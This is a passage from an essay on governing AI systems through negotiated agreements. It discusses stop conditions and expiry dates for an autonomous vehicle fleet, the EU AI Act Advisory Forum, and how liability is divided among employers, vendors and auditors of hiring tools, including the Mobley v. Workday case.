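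Once the auditor detects a breach, there is no time to negotiate again. The parties can therefore include a *stop condition* in the agreement, a rule for what must happen if a measurement passes a limit. For example, if near misses exceed 70 per week for two consecutive weeks, the company must withdraw the update within a day. An operator can carry this out without deciding how much risk is fair, because the parties have already decided that.

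If stopping meant that the company took all the cars off the road, people would return to ordinary cars, which kill 45 passengers and 45 pedestrians a year in the first city. That is worse for both groups than setting A. A sensible stop condition would instead return the fleet to the last software version that met the agreement.

An *expiry date* deals with slower changes, such as better sensors or new attitudes to risk. If the company's permission to run the fleet lapses after two years, the company has a reason to return to the negotiations, even if the existing terms suit it. But someone has to enforce the date. A bias audit in New York is valid for only a year, yet Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 audit reports they had from 2023. An expiry date can also hurt the weaker side. In the city with heavy vehicles, pedestrians would face 60 deaths a year if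 the permission lapsed, so they might accept worse terms to renew it. Keeping the old terms in force for a few months while the parties negotiate could avoid this.

Some changes must be decided before the agreement expires, and a standing body can decide them without assembling everyone again. The EU's AI Act has an Advisory Forum that brings together commercial and non-commercial interests. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November its members elected two co-chairs for two years, one from a civil society organisation and the other from a Portuguese AI company. The AI Office briefed them on its enforcement work. Such a forum can raise concerns quickly, but it can only advise. Passengers and pedestrians could go further and let a standing committee adjust the fleet's near-miss limit within a range they had agreed. Larger changes would go back to the groups.

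### The problem of many hands

Sharing decisions can make it harder to hold anyone responsible for the result. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a harm, each may have done too little to deserve blame. Defenders of individual oversight can say that a rejected borrower can at least confront the loan officer. But if a hiring model treats an applicant unfairly, the employer may blame the vendor, the vendor may blame the data, and the auditor may claim to have followed the agreed method.

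Divided responsibility also weakens the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a fault will cause $100,000 of damage, and five organisations would each have to pay a fifth of it. Any of them could fix the fault for $30,000, but would save only $20,000. Unless they agree to split the cost, none will act. If one of them owed the whole $100,000, it would have a financial reason to fix the fault itself.

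An agreement can name a duty-holder who must answer for any breach, no matter who caused it. New York City's Local Law 144 names the employer, but this was only partly successful. Most employers lease their tools, and *Null Compliance* explains that neither they nor their auditors usually have direct access to the model's training data and inner workings. The city has no power over vendors based elsewhere. Employers can stop using a biased tool or press the vendor to change it, but they generally cannot repair it themselves.

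Courts may be starting to close this gap. The National Law Review's *AI Employment Law* explains that American employers remain liable under federal discrimination law when a vendor's tool makes or influences a decision. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who said he had applied for more than 150 jobs through Workday's website sued the vendor, alleging that its AI discriminated against older applicants. In 2024 the court let his claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent because they had delegated screening to it. In 2025 it conditionally allowed a collective action on the age claims. These rulings do not establish that the software discriminated. If the agency theory succeeds, an applicant could hold both the employer and the vendor responsible.

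New York is considering a broader consumer protection rule that, according to WilmerHale, would prevent a company from avoiding liability by blaming the technology it used for the violation.

In the fleet agreement, the carmaker is the natural duty-holder because it controls the software. It would compensate anyone injured because of a breach, even if a supplier wrote the faulty code, and could then recover the money from the supplier. The agreement would need a separate duty to compensate pedestrians injured by a car that was complying with every term.

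The agreement could also name an individual, such as the executive who approves each software update. She would have a strong personal reason to read the auditor's figures before signing. But without the authority, time and information to refuse an unsafe update, she could take the blame for a system other people chose, like the police officers in Detroit.
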